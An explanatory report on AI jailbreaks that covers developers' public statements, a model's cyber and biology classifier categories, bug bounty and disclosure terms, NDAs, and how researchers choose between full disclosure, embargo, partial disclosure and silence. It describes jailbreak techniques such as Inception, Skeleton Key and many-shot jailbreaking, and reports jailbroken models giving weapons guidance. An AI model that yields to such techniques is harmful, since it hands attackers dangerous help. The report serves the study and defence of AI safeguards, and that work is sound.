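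Anthropic found it hard to separate harmful uses from legitimate research because that research often involves dangerous material. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom.

Anthropic openly said that the broad block also had a commercial purpose. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, even for customers with no interest in biology. On 7 August 2026 the company introduced a classifier that, in its own tests, sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model, so users could get help with topics such as laboratory results and symptoms. Anthropic still blocked requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug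 development.

### What Fable 5's classifiers block in cybersecurity

In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block. The table below gives examples from each category.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
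|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malicious software; sabotage of power or water systems; evading security tools; removing stolen data from a victim's devices | Block all requests |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests; code that exploits a flaw; security assessments of industrial, telecom and payment systems; finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
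| Low-risk dual use | Gathering public information about networks or people; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding; debugging; installing patches; analysing logs; taking malicious software apart to study it; training courses | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |
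| Outside these classifiers | Scams without malicious software; cheating in games; collecting data from websites automatically; stealing from cryptocurrency wallets | Separate classifiers block some of these; Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful |

Anthropic mainly considers how much an ability helps attackers compared with defenders. It prohibits some techniques that it admits defenders regularly use, because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm. The high-risk category includes ordinary professional work, such as searching for flaws in a company's products under a bug bounty. In these cases, the decision depends on who is asking and who authorized the work.

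Finding software flaws falls into one of two categories, depending on whether other widely available models can find the same flaws. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help defenders, who can't fix flaws they don't know about, but not to give attackers flaws that only top experts would otherwise discover. The boundary therefore moves as competitors' models improve. If a rival releases a model that can find a certain kind of flaw, a request that was high-risk in July may be low-risk by September, even though the request and Fable 5's answer haven't changed.

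The list makes it easier to check a claim that somebody has jailbroken Fable 5. The classifiers have worked as intended if a screenshot shows the model debugging a program or explaining a famous old flaw, but they have failed if it shows working ransomware. Results in the low-risk category are harder to interpret, because Anthropic allows many of these requests and blocks many others. The list also describes what Anthropic intends the classifiers to do without giving figures for how often they do it, and Anthropic may change the categories.

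### "Not currently possible for any model provider"

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said that testers had found no universal jailbreak. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, pointed out that the company had not said whether testers had found partial ones. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to the model because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic replied that day that it suspected "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider". It added that narrow jailbreaks work against every safeguard in the industry, and that people would probably find universal ones in time.

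Anthropic had an obvious interest in arguing to the government that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to withdraw a commercial product, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases by all the leading developers. But it had told customers much the same at the launch, before the order. On 30 June, with the order lifted, Anthropic repeated that making any model fully robust is "probably impossible", but left out the word "currently", which it had used earlier.

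CNAS reaches a similar conclusion from how machine learning works. A model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse. Better examples make it more accurate, but no set of examples makes it right about every possible request, so some gaps always remain. This is a good argument that a perfect defence is out of reach with present methods. But governments and customers need to know how many gaps a particular model has and how long an attacker would need to find one, and the argument doesn't establish either.

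Anthropic also compared jailbreaks with software flaws. It noted that no program is free of flaws either, but that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. The comparison supports the case against demanding perfection, but it also implies that customers should expect less from a fix to a model than from a software patch.

None of the statements from OpenAI, Microsoft or Anthropic promised complete resistance to jailbreaks. Between 2022 and 2026, the companies' descriptions of the risk changed less than their responses to it. In 2022, OpenAI asked ChatGPT's first users for feedback. In 2024, Microsoft told its customers to add filters and limit the damage. In 2026, Anthropic took on more of the work itself, through the classifiers and monitoring around Fable 5.

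### How the companies differ

OpenAI's recent statements are closest to Anthropic's, both in the safeguards they describe and in admitting that these also affect harmless users. Its notice about Astra also gave a refusal rate for cyber jailbreaks, which is much more specific than the earlier wording, "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions".

Microsoft sells access to other developers' models as well as its own products, and much of its guidance is for a different audience, businesses that have to configure filters, permissions and alerts themselves. Customers who ignore the guidance may have weaker protection.

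Google's public position on jailbreaks seems inconsistent. It plays them down with its "own session" argument, yet Anthropic named Google, along with Amazon and Microsoft, as a partner in drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity. The proposed scale measures what an attacker gains, which would hardly matter if the effects stayed within one session. Google could hold both positions if it considers most jailbreaks trivial and a few serious.

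Meta differs because it has let anyone download many of its Llama models, which puts most safeguards out of its control. The Skeleton Key jailbreak worked on a version of Llama 3, among other models. Microsoft could put a filter in front of the copies on its own cloud service, but people who ran the model elsewhere had to protect it themselves or leave it as it was. Anthropic did not name Meta or OpenAI among its partners on the severity scale, though it invited other developers to join.

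### Why the statements changed

The best explanation for the warnings about biology is that models became more capable. In 2024, the Skeleton Key jailbreak got seven models to answer questions about bioweapons, which Microsoft treated as one of many kinds of harmful content. Two years later, Anthropic considered misuse of models in biology potentially catastrophic. Since jailbreaks could already get answers on the subject in 2024, the main difference is how useful the companies believed those answers were.

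The evidence for that belief comes largely from the companies' own tests, and a developer that calls its model dangerous is also advertising how capable the model is. But Anthropic blocked nearly all biology requests even though this frustrated paying customers, which makes it less likely that the warning was only marketing. The spread of agents also mattered to Microsoft. A jailbroken assistant that can reset accounts is a greater risk than one that can only write, even if both use the same model.

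As defences improved, companies could make more specific claims about jailbreaks. There was little point in distinguishing universal from narrow jailbreaks when one prompt from the internet unlocked everything. According to CNAS, in January 2026 one of Anthropic's defences withstood more than 1,700 hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak, the first time its methods had achieved this. A company with such a result can say that nobody has yet found a universal jailbreak, which is more informative than a general warning that the model sometimes fails.

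Attacks also improved. In February 2026, UK AISI developed an automated way to find jailbreaks using only a model's visible responses. CNAS says the method made jailbreaks easier to find, and argues that developers often have to block more harmless requests to stay similarly safe against such attacks. Stronger attacks may therefore partly explain Fable 5's wide safety margin, along with the model's greater abilities, but Anthropic's explanations don't show how much each contributed.

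Outside pressure had its clearest effect after the government's order. Anthropic maintained that the reported technique had unlocked only routine defensive work and none of the model's unique hacking abilities. Yet within three weeks it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, accepting that this would also block harmless coding requests more often. By its own account of the risk, the company had little reason to make that tradeoff so quickly, but the order had taken its newest models offline. Anthropic worked with the government on the fix and said these events had made clear the need for a shared way to assess jailbreaks.

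Other changes have no single identifiable cause. Microsoft doesn't date its current classification or explain in it why dangerous answers can now count even if only the attacker sees them. Stronger models, the reports Microsoft received and its customers' concerns could each have contributed. Anthropic attributes the looser biology safeguards of August 2026 to rewritten rules, advice from experts and new training data for the classifier. It also knew that the original block was frustrating legitimate users, but its account doesn't show whether their complaints sped up the change.

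## Which reports of jailbreaks do AI companies accept, and what happens to them?

Companies that warn the public about jailbreaks often give researchers no official way to report one. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for such reports in August 2026. Both companies admit only approved applicants to their paid jailbreak programmes. Anthropic also takes reports of hacking-related jailbreaks from anyone. For most other jailbreaks, a researcher has to use a general email address, a feedback button or a personal contact.

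### A survey of 264 companies

Piao and colleagues conducted the widest survey of disclosure policies. They drew their sample of 264 AI vendors from lists of AI products that Gartner, a market research firm, publishes in nine categories, and counted each company once. For each company, they looked for a security.txt file, which tells researchers where to report flaws, and searched the company's website and the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr. They found 168 documents, ranging from full bounty rules to a single email address.

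Two of the researchers independently sorted the same 100 passages about AI into categories. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.816, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One of them then sorted the other 322. The team also compared archived versions of the policies to see when companies had changed their rules.

Ninety-six companies (36%) had no channel for reporting any kind of flaw. Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% had unpaid disclosure programmes, and the remaining 21 companies gave only a contact address. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. But the sample includes many companies that don't build the models people jailbreak. Among those that do, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science platforms.

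Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three postures:

- **Proactive (46 vendors).** Nine of these encourage reports about AI and explain how to test for flaws. Another 29 simply add AI products or types of flaw to their existing rules. The other eight, including OpenAI, don't reward reports about AI under the policies in the study but offer a separate route for them.
- **Silent (115 vendors).** Their policies don't mention AI, though they may still accept a report. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, fixed a prompt injection flaw that its policy didn't cover explicitly.
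- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** This group combines the 96 vendors that have no channel with seven that explicitly refuse reports about AI.

These labels are a poor guide to how a company treats jailbreaks. Google and Meta are both among the nine companies in the most welcoming group because they explain in detail which AI flaws they want to hear about, yet both reject jailbreak reports. The restrictive group is also mixed, since a start-up that has never published a security address may still be willing to read a report.

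Companies that pay for AI flaws usually pay at least as much for them as for other flaws. The team found 33 bounty programs with public rewards for AI flaws. Twenty offered the same rewards as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most comparable flaws, and four paid less. No program paid more for an AI flaw than its top reward for a software flaw.

In the version they presented at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 reported AI incidents and 260 academic articles. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only about 5% of vendors accepted reports on such content. The researchers consider this comparison less precise than their reading of the policies, partly because the incident database depends on what journalists and the public notice and submit. About 70% of the mentions of AI in policies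 dated from 2023 and 2024, compared with roughly 45% of the incidents and articles, so most vendors that wrote rules for AI rushed to do so after ChatGPT came out.

### The terms at six large developers

The table gives the most recent documented terms for reporting a jailbreak, most of them from March to August 2026. It leaves out bounties for ordinary software flaws. The entries for Anthropic's cyber programme, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok) come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The others come from the companies' own policies and announcements, except the safety bounty's top payment, which comes from a news report.

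| Company and channel | Jailbreaks accepted | Payment | NDA | Who grades | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biology, starting with GPT-5.6 | Up to $50,000 | Yes | OpenAI | Only with permission |
| OpenAI, safety bounty | None as a rule; possible exceptions | Up to $7,500 | Unclear | OpenAI | Unclear |
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biology | Up to $35,000 | Yes | Anthropic | Only with permission, even after a fix |
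| Anthropic, cyber programme | Hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | No | Anthropic | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
| Google | None; feedback buttons in the product | None | No | Google | No agreed terms |
| Microsoft | Some harmful answers, case by case | Unclear | Unclear | Microsoft | Unclear |
| Meta | None | None | No | Nobody | No agreed terms |
| SpaceXAI | None in its bounty; a safety email address | None | No | SpaceXAI | No agreed terms |

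Where a company has no agreed terms, researchers haven't promised to keep their findings confidential, but they also have no assurance that the company won't take action against them. Testing for harmful answers normally breaks a developer's usage policy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that safe harbour may not clearly apply if the company's security programme excludes jailbreaks.

Microsoft's policy is the hardest to categorize. The company changed its rules on AI flaws more often than any other vendor in the study by Piao and colleagues, mostly to adjust rewards. But its June 2026 classification gives harmful content no severity rating. Bounties usually depend on severity, so it's unclear what a report of harmful content would earn.

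The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has graded AI developers' safety practices since 2024, looked at disclosure and bug bounties for its Summer 2026 index. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the institute's expert panel gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. A C+ means uneven testing and little outside input. The category covers much more than jailbreak reports, which may be why Google got the same grade as two companies that pay for such reports.

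### How the programmes have changed since 2023

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023 with rewards of up to $20,000. It told researchers to report model safety problems through a separate form because those problems needed extensive work by specialists, as TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported. Two years later the company raised the top reward to $100,000, as ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reported, but jailbreaks remained outside the main programme.

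In July 2025, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited vetted researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks. OpenAI would pay $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the agent answer ten questions on biology and chemistry, starting from a new conversation, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts.

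OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but reduced the test to five questions, all on biology, and required that the attack not trigger moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the prize. OpenAI had previously promised the full prize only to the first successful entrant.

OpenAI's public safety bounty, which opened in March 2026, accepts reports of prompt injection, harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of the company's confidential information and ways of evading account bans. According to SecurityWeek, the programme runs on Bugcrowd under the security bounty's rules, with some additions. Quinn reported that it pays up to $7,500.

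OpenAI's newer bounty excludes jailbreaks, such as those that make a model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would find. But it may reward a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix. OpenAI excluded model safety problems from its original bounty because it thought they had no such fix, but a researcher can now try to show that a particular problem has one.

In November 2026 OpenAI raised its rewards for software flaws again. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws had more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI now pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, or $172,000 with bonuses for a good report and for loyalty to the programme. It applied the new ranges to reports still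 awaiting payment and offered to top up bounties from the previous 30 days. It had paid Hacktron's $6,500 bounty on 1 September, about a month too early to qualify for the top-up.

OpenAI therefore offers more for a universal biology jailbreak than its ordinary maximum for a critical software flaw, though only half as much as for an exceptional one. These rewards suggest that the company doesn't consider jailbreaks trivial. But the limits on who may report a jailbreak, and on what they may say afterwards, are much tighter than those for software flaws.

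Anthropic has also raised its maximum reward for a universal jailbreak, from $15,000 in 2024 to $35,000 under the later terms in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. People can apply at any time. Those Anthropic accepts receive a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a copy of its most advanced model, protected by classifiers. Anthropic decides at its sole discretion whether the model's answers reveal enough to qualify, and pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate they are.

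Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology bounties may pay little or nothing for a narrow jailbreak that helps with one crucial step in making a weapon, since both companies want a technique that works across a whole set of questions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the two programmes as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's 2026 announcements mention only biology. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons would have to ask whether either company wants it.

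Anthropic's cyber programme works very differently. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, publish the finding once Anthropic has agreed the timing, and tell other companies whose models have the same weakness. The programme doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the US government's order on Fable 5 gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it handled hacking-related reports credibly. Anthropic set up the programme after that order, which supports their explanation.

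Anthropic may also have worried that security researchers, who are used to coordinated disclosure, would ignore a programme that required permanent silence. In biology, it may have worried that a leaked answer about a pathogen could do harm that no later fix could undo. That risk would justify more caution with biology, though not necessarily secrecy without an end date.

Google and Microsoft were among the first companies to clarify their rules for AI flaws. In 2023 both began accepting reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers. Academics had published the first such attack seven years earlier. Google and Meta still excluded jailbreaks in August 2026. SpaceXAI directed reports of "model issues" from its bounty program to a safety email address, the same one Barton-Cooper had tried the previous October.

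### What happened to particular reports

Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025, when the company was still called xAI, to report a universal jailbreak. The message included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. xAI may have read the report and fixed the problem without answering, but Barton-Cooper had no way to know.

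Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting options inside Google's product. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it offensive, unsafe or a harmful action. Google did not confirm that it had received the feedback and offered no way to track it. A separate form, for content that breaks the law in the user's country, carries a warning that Google may take no action. Users could report individual answers, but neither option had a suitable place to describe a technique for producing more of them.

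The test can't establish what Google's staff do with the feedback they receive, but it does show that the buttons fall short of what the British government asked of AI companies. The request, reproduced in the blog post *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting*, called for "clear, user-friendly, and publicly described processes" for reports of flaws in models and told companies to draw on established practice for software flaws. A thumbs-down button is user-friendly, but it doesn't follow established practice, which includes acknowledging reports.

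The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has shown that the established process can handle at least the reporting of a jailbreak. Its note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that worked with almost the same wording on services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others. David Kuzsmar reported one, called Inception, and Jacob Liddle reported the other. CERT/CC notified five developers on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published the note on 25 April, crediting both researchers. The first five developers had 50 days before publication, close to CERT/CC's customary 45, but X had only 17.

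The CERT/CC note included a statement from only one company, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X. DeepSeek considered the finding a "traditional jailbreak attack", not a flaw in the system's architecture, and said it would keep improving its protections. But CERT/CC also reported in the note that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, so it is unclear which companies fixed the problem. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, which may help explain the companies' lack of interest.

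Inception came up again in December 2026. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that a security researcher working with CERT/CC staff had described seven jailbreaks in July. The jailbreaks produced answers that included instructions for making illegal drugs and advice on enriching uranium for weapons. Two of them worked on Claude, and the researcher reported both to Anthropic, which marked them as "resolved".

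A few days before Anthropic went public, the researcher tried Inception again and found that exactly the same prompts worked on Claude. The researcher said Anthropic did not answer the reports about this, and argued that even the most basic blocklist should have caught the prompts.

This is one person's account, but such a failure is plausible. Anthropic might have blocked the technique on its existing models and then released a new one that was vulnerable to it. When Tarn Software repairs a permission check, the repair normally stays in the next version, and engineers can write a test that fails if it disappears. An AI developer can similarly test each new model against old jailbreaks, and known prompts are the easiest to test.

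Staff might also have marked the reports as resolved because they had finished dealing with them, whether or not the jailbreak still worked. Anthropic may not have considered the answers a high priority, since it concentrates its strongest safeguards on biology and hacking. None of these explanations would excuse leaving the researcher without a reply. A technique called Inception had been public since CERT/CC's note about a year and a half earlier, so if this was the same technique, attackers had had plenty of time to learn it.

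Well-connected researchers, such as Gleave at FAR.AI, do somewhat better, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave still describe companies that listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for a fix, and don't promise to act. They have sometimes needed personal contacts to get a report to the right team. The problem predates ChatGPT. Piao and colleagues mention an earlier group that reported a weakness in several companies' language software, received little response, and found that most had not fixed it at the time.

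These cases probably make the companies look worse than they are, because a researcher who gets a prompt reply and a fix has less reason to write an article. OpenAI reproduces and fixes some jailbreaks that outsiders report. xAI's silence and the repeat of Inception are still serious if the accounts are accurate, but they don't show how common such failures are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to publish how often jailbreaks turn up in each model, how severe they are and how long they take to fix, which would make it possible to tell.

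### The dispute over NDAs

A company has a reason to want a dangerous jailbreak kept secret until it fixes the flaw, because if the finder posts the technique, other people can use it to obtain the same information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this argument. Anthropic also uses its NDA to protect the biology questions and details of its classifiers. If the questions leaked, entrants could prepare for those alone, and the bounty would become a worse test of whether a jailbreak was universal.

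The NDAs go much further than an embargo, which would protect the technique only until the flaw was fixed. Participants in Anthropic's programme may disclose that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need express consent to discuss any jailbreak they find, including one that Anthropic has already fixed. OpenAI's terms for its earlier biology bounties covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", which appears to include what OpenAI says in a dispute over whether a submission deserved a reward.

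Companies have a good reason to keep a jailbreak's exact prompt secret for a long time, because fixes to models are partial and the same jailbreak may work on a competitor's model. But this doesn't justify stopping a researcher from disclosing that a universal jailbreak existed and that the company took six weeks to block it. Customers and governments could use that information, and it would give attackers very little help.

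The second objection is that the NDA may stop researchers from warning other affected companies. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and reports it through OpenAI's bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it legally unclear whether the researcher may then warn the other two. OpenAI could warn them itself, since all three belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has brokered an agreement for sharing such information. But the researcher couldn't make sure that it did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a shared clearinghouse to pass on these reports, but an NDA clause permitting warnings to affected developers would solve much of the problem sooner. Anthropic already allows such warnings in its cyber programme.

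Anthropic's biology terms also let the company use, share and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them. It could therefore describe a participant's jailbreak in a research paper, even though the participant would still need permission to mention it.

NDAs may also discourage people from reporting at all. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, many commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, made similar complaints. One said the work was very much in their area but an NDA was "a lot to ask". Others pointed out that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submission.

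People who comment on such announcements are not a representative sample, and nobody has measured how many capable researchers stay away. OpenAI doubled its reward less than three months later but didn't give a reason. It may have wanted to attract reluctant researchers, or jailbreaks may have become harder to find.

Some researchers who refuse to sign an NDA publish their jailbreaks on X, where attackers can read them before the developer has a fix. Anthropic has written that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market. This is a reason to pay researchers, and a paid programme with an NDA is probably safer than no programme. But credit matters a great deal to people who build their careers on published findings, so the payment has to outweigh losing it.

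Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower NDA that would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. It would also let them inform governments and other affected developers. The main difficulty is that a skilled attacker can sometimes reconstruct a technique from a short description, so somebody would have to decide how general the description must be. Security researchers and vendors already negotiate this for software advisories. On the arguments so far, the narrower NDA would keep most of the protection companies need without imposing an indefinite silence that they have not justified.

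### Does fear of lawsuits explain the silence?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore reports partly for legal reasons. If a jailbroken model later helps someone commit a serious crime, the victims might sue the company for negligence, and a detailed reply to an earlier report would help them prove that the company knew about the danger. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that this fear could discourage developers from documenting risks at all.

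Some evidence suggests that AI companies worry about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm from advanced AI, and withdrew its support after public criticism. Anthropic opposed the bill from the start. OpenAI's testimony shows that it wanted protection from large claims, but not that any company left a jailbreak report unanswered to avoid creating a record.

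Not replying to reports would also be legally risky. Barton-Cooper has a copy of the message to xAI and the automated reply, so a court could see that the company had received a warning. A jury might think worse of a company that ignored a warning than of one that investigated and fixed the problem too slowly. Lawyers might still advise staff to put as little as possible in writing, and a company might follow that advice without telling its safety team to ignore reports.

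A company may leave an email unanswered for simpler reasons, such as a small safety team, an inbox full of screenshots of rude answers, or having nobody assigned to reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that under-resourced teams and disorganisation could explain some of the silence. OpenAI and Anthropic face much the same risk of lawsuits, yet both pay researchers for detailed evidence that their models can give dangerous answers, so fear of liability can be only part of the reason another company doesn't respond to the same kind of evidence.

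## How do researchers decide what to publish, and when?

A researcher who finds a jailbreak can publish the whole technique immediately, publish it after an embargo, announce the finding without the method, or stay silent. Most security researchers now choose an embargo for ordinary software flaws. The decision is harder for jailbreaks because the developer may have no channel for reports, a fix may be only partial, and the people at risk often can't protect themselves even if they know about the problem.

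### Publishing everything at once

Immediate publication makes the most sense when a developer ignores private reports, because a public post is harder to ignore. A public post also reaches every developer at the same time, including those the researcher would not have thought to contact. The classifier that Peng and colleagues tested needed only one successful example of each jailbreak technique, and a public post gives that example to anyone building a defence. It also lets other researchers check whether the jailbreak works.

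In July 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues came close to this approach with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program automatically generated text that, when added to a forbidden request, made a model answer it. The program needed access to a model's weights, so the team ran it on open models, but the resulting text often also worked on closed chatbots such as ChatGPT.

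The team told the companies behind the closed models about its findings before publishing, so it expected some of the printed examples to stop working. It did not say in the paper how much notice it gave them. The team held back very little and released its code along with the method. It argued that the techniques were simple, that similar ones were already in the literature, and that any dedicated group could have found them. Since many handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating, it judged that publishing would add little harm for the time being.

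Despite the advance notice, one of the published examples still worked on ChatGPT when Willison (2023) tried it on the day the paper came out. Blocking that example would have achieved little, because anyone with the code could generate more. The researchers doubted that developers could ever fully fix the problem.

Their argument about harm was reasonable in 2023, but it gets weaker as models improve.

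Since the 1990s, supporters of full disclosure have counted on publicity to force companies to fix flaws, but this may not work for jailbreaks. The hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who usually publishes jailbreaks at once, told VentureBeat in *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* that, to Pliny's knowledge, no company had ever fully patched one of them. When people reported that a prompt had stopped working, a few retries or small changes of wording got it working again.

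That is a jailbreaker's assessment of their own work, and the interview predates the classifiers used with current models. But if the assessment was accurate at the time, publishing had given attackers the techniques without leading to lasting fixes.

Attackers want jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak chatbots for help troubleshooting weapons and planning attacks. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a commercial hacking tool that a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim built on jailbroken Claude models. These cases are stronger evidence of demand for jailbreaks than of harm from publishing them, because attackers can also find jailbreaks themselves or buy them.

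Some researchers publish immediately because they have fallen out with a company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities, and they treat the case as a warning to vendors that make legal threats or break promises to people who report flaws.

### Publishing after an embargo

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that under older software security norms, embargoes lasted a few months, during which researchers could still privately tell other affected parties.

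Nasr, Carlini and colleagues followed these norms closely in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They found a simple but odd request that made ChatGPT stop replying conversationally and reproduce text it had memorised during training. With about $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 passages, some containing personal details.

The team discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, after a 90-day embargo. It also shared its findings with the developers of the open models it had studied. It published the method, including the request itself, but blacked out personal information in the examples.

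This flaw suited an embargo better than most jailbreaks do. It exposed confidential data, which makes it a vulnerability under the standard definition. The team also believed that the attack on ChatGPT did not work on other companies' products, so only one company needed time to fix it. But the researchers warned that blocking one odd request would leave the memorised text in the model, where somebody might extract it another way.

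When a jailbreak works on many models, the researcher has to choose between waiting for the slowest developer and publishing while some models are still vulnerable. CERT/CC faced this problem in 2025, when the companies affected by the Inception jailbreak had between 17 and 50 days' notice.

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Many-shot jailbreaking*, which described a technique that exploited the very long prompts newer models could accept. The technique worked on Anthropic's own models and on competitors'. Anthropic briefed other developers and some academics before describing the method publicly, but did not say how far in advance. By then it had added defences to its own systems, one of which cut the technique's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test.

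Anthropic published partly because it wanted other researchers to help find a better fix and expected someone else to discover the technique soon. It also thought that the models of the time did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks. The first two reasons would still apply to a similar discovery today, but the third would be much harder to defend for a technique that worked on biology questions, given what Anthropic has since said about Fable 5.

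Anthropic was generous to warn its competitors, since it could have fixed its own models and let the others find out from the paper. But it also chose the publication date, with its own defences already in place. An independent researcher has less reason to favour one company's schedule over another's, but also has fewer contacts for warning all of them.

Embargoes fail when the delay doesn't lead to a fix. For a model with public weights, a technique published after 90 days is as useful to attackers as one published on the first day. A developer of closed models may fix its current model and then release a vulnerable successor, as may have happened with Inception. Leading AI companies now release new models every few weeks or months, and a researcher can't extend an embargo to cover all of them.

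### Publishing the finding without the method

Researchers can also tell the public that a jailbreak exists, which models it affects and how harmful the answers were, while sharing the technique only with developers and trusted testers. Customers and governments rarely need more than the public details. For example, the most useful fact about UK AISI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 was that it took six hours to develop, and knowing that doesn't help anyone reproduce it.

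Transluce takes this approach to details that would help someone produce dangerous chemical or biological material. It is especially cautious about models with public weights and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch. In these cases, it may give the developer more detail than it gives the public.

Transluce may also withhold some of its attack text so it can later check whether a fix worked. Suppose an evaluator has 50 prompts based on one technique and gives the developer ten of them. If the developer's new classifier blocks those ten but misses most of the other 40, it has learned the examples but not the technique. The evaluator could not run this test after publishing all 50.

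Findings are hard for outsiders to check when researchers withhold the method. In July 2026 Pliny withheld a claimed universal jailbreak, departing from the usual practice of publishing at once. A month earlier, Anthropic had disputed Pliny's claim to have "liberated" Fable 5. Unless someone independent has tested a secret technique, readers have to trust the finder's judgement that it is universal. Definitions of "universal" also vary, so two honest people could disagree about the same technique.

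Researchers can reduce this problem by explaining how they tested. Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) recommends in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators state why they developed a test, which risks it covers and in what contexts the results apply. A jailbreak researcher could also report the number of requests, the success rate and who judged the answers without revealing any prompts. A government tester could confirm the result privately.

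Even a careful summary gives attackers some information, and one that names the most vulnerable models shows them where to start. Barton-Cooper and Gleave refer to research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. A skilled attacker may therefore need only a hint about which techniques to combine.

I think withholding a finished prompt still has some value for closed models, even though the ingredients are available to everyone, because an attacker who has to find a working combination is more exposed to monitoring than one who copies the prompt. Withholding it has much less value for models that attackers can run privately.

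### Staying silent

Researchers have the strongest case for staying silent when nobody can fix the flaw and news of it would mainly help attackers. For instance, a researcher might find that a particular downloadable model gives accurate help with a biological weapon after a simple change. The developer can't recall the copies, and an announcement would tell attackers which model to use. Even then, the researcher could privately warn a government, and the developer could at least avoid repeating the mistake in its next model.

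Most researchers who stay silent about a flaw probably do so less because of such reasoning than because of legal and practical obstacles. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, found that many researchers do not report the flaws they discover, and that others tell only one developer even though several companies' systems have the same flaw. They blame a lack of legal protection and of any system for distributing reports. Other researchers stay silent because they have signed an NDA.

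Withholding a flaw from the public is much easier to defend than withholding it from the developer. A private report carries a small risk of a leak, but if the researcher doesn't report the flaw, it remains until somebody else finds it, and that person may not report it either. A researcher who fears legal trouble may still reasonably decide that reporting carries too much personal risk.

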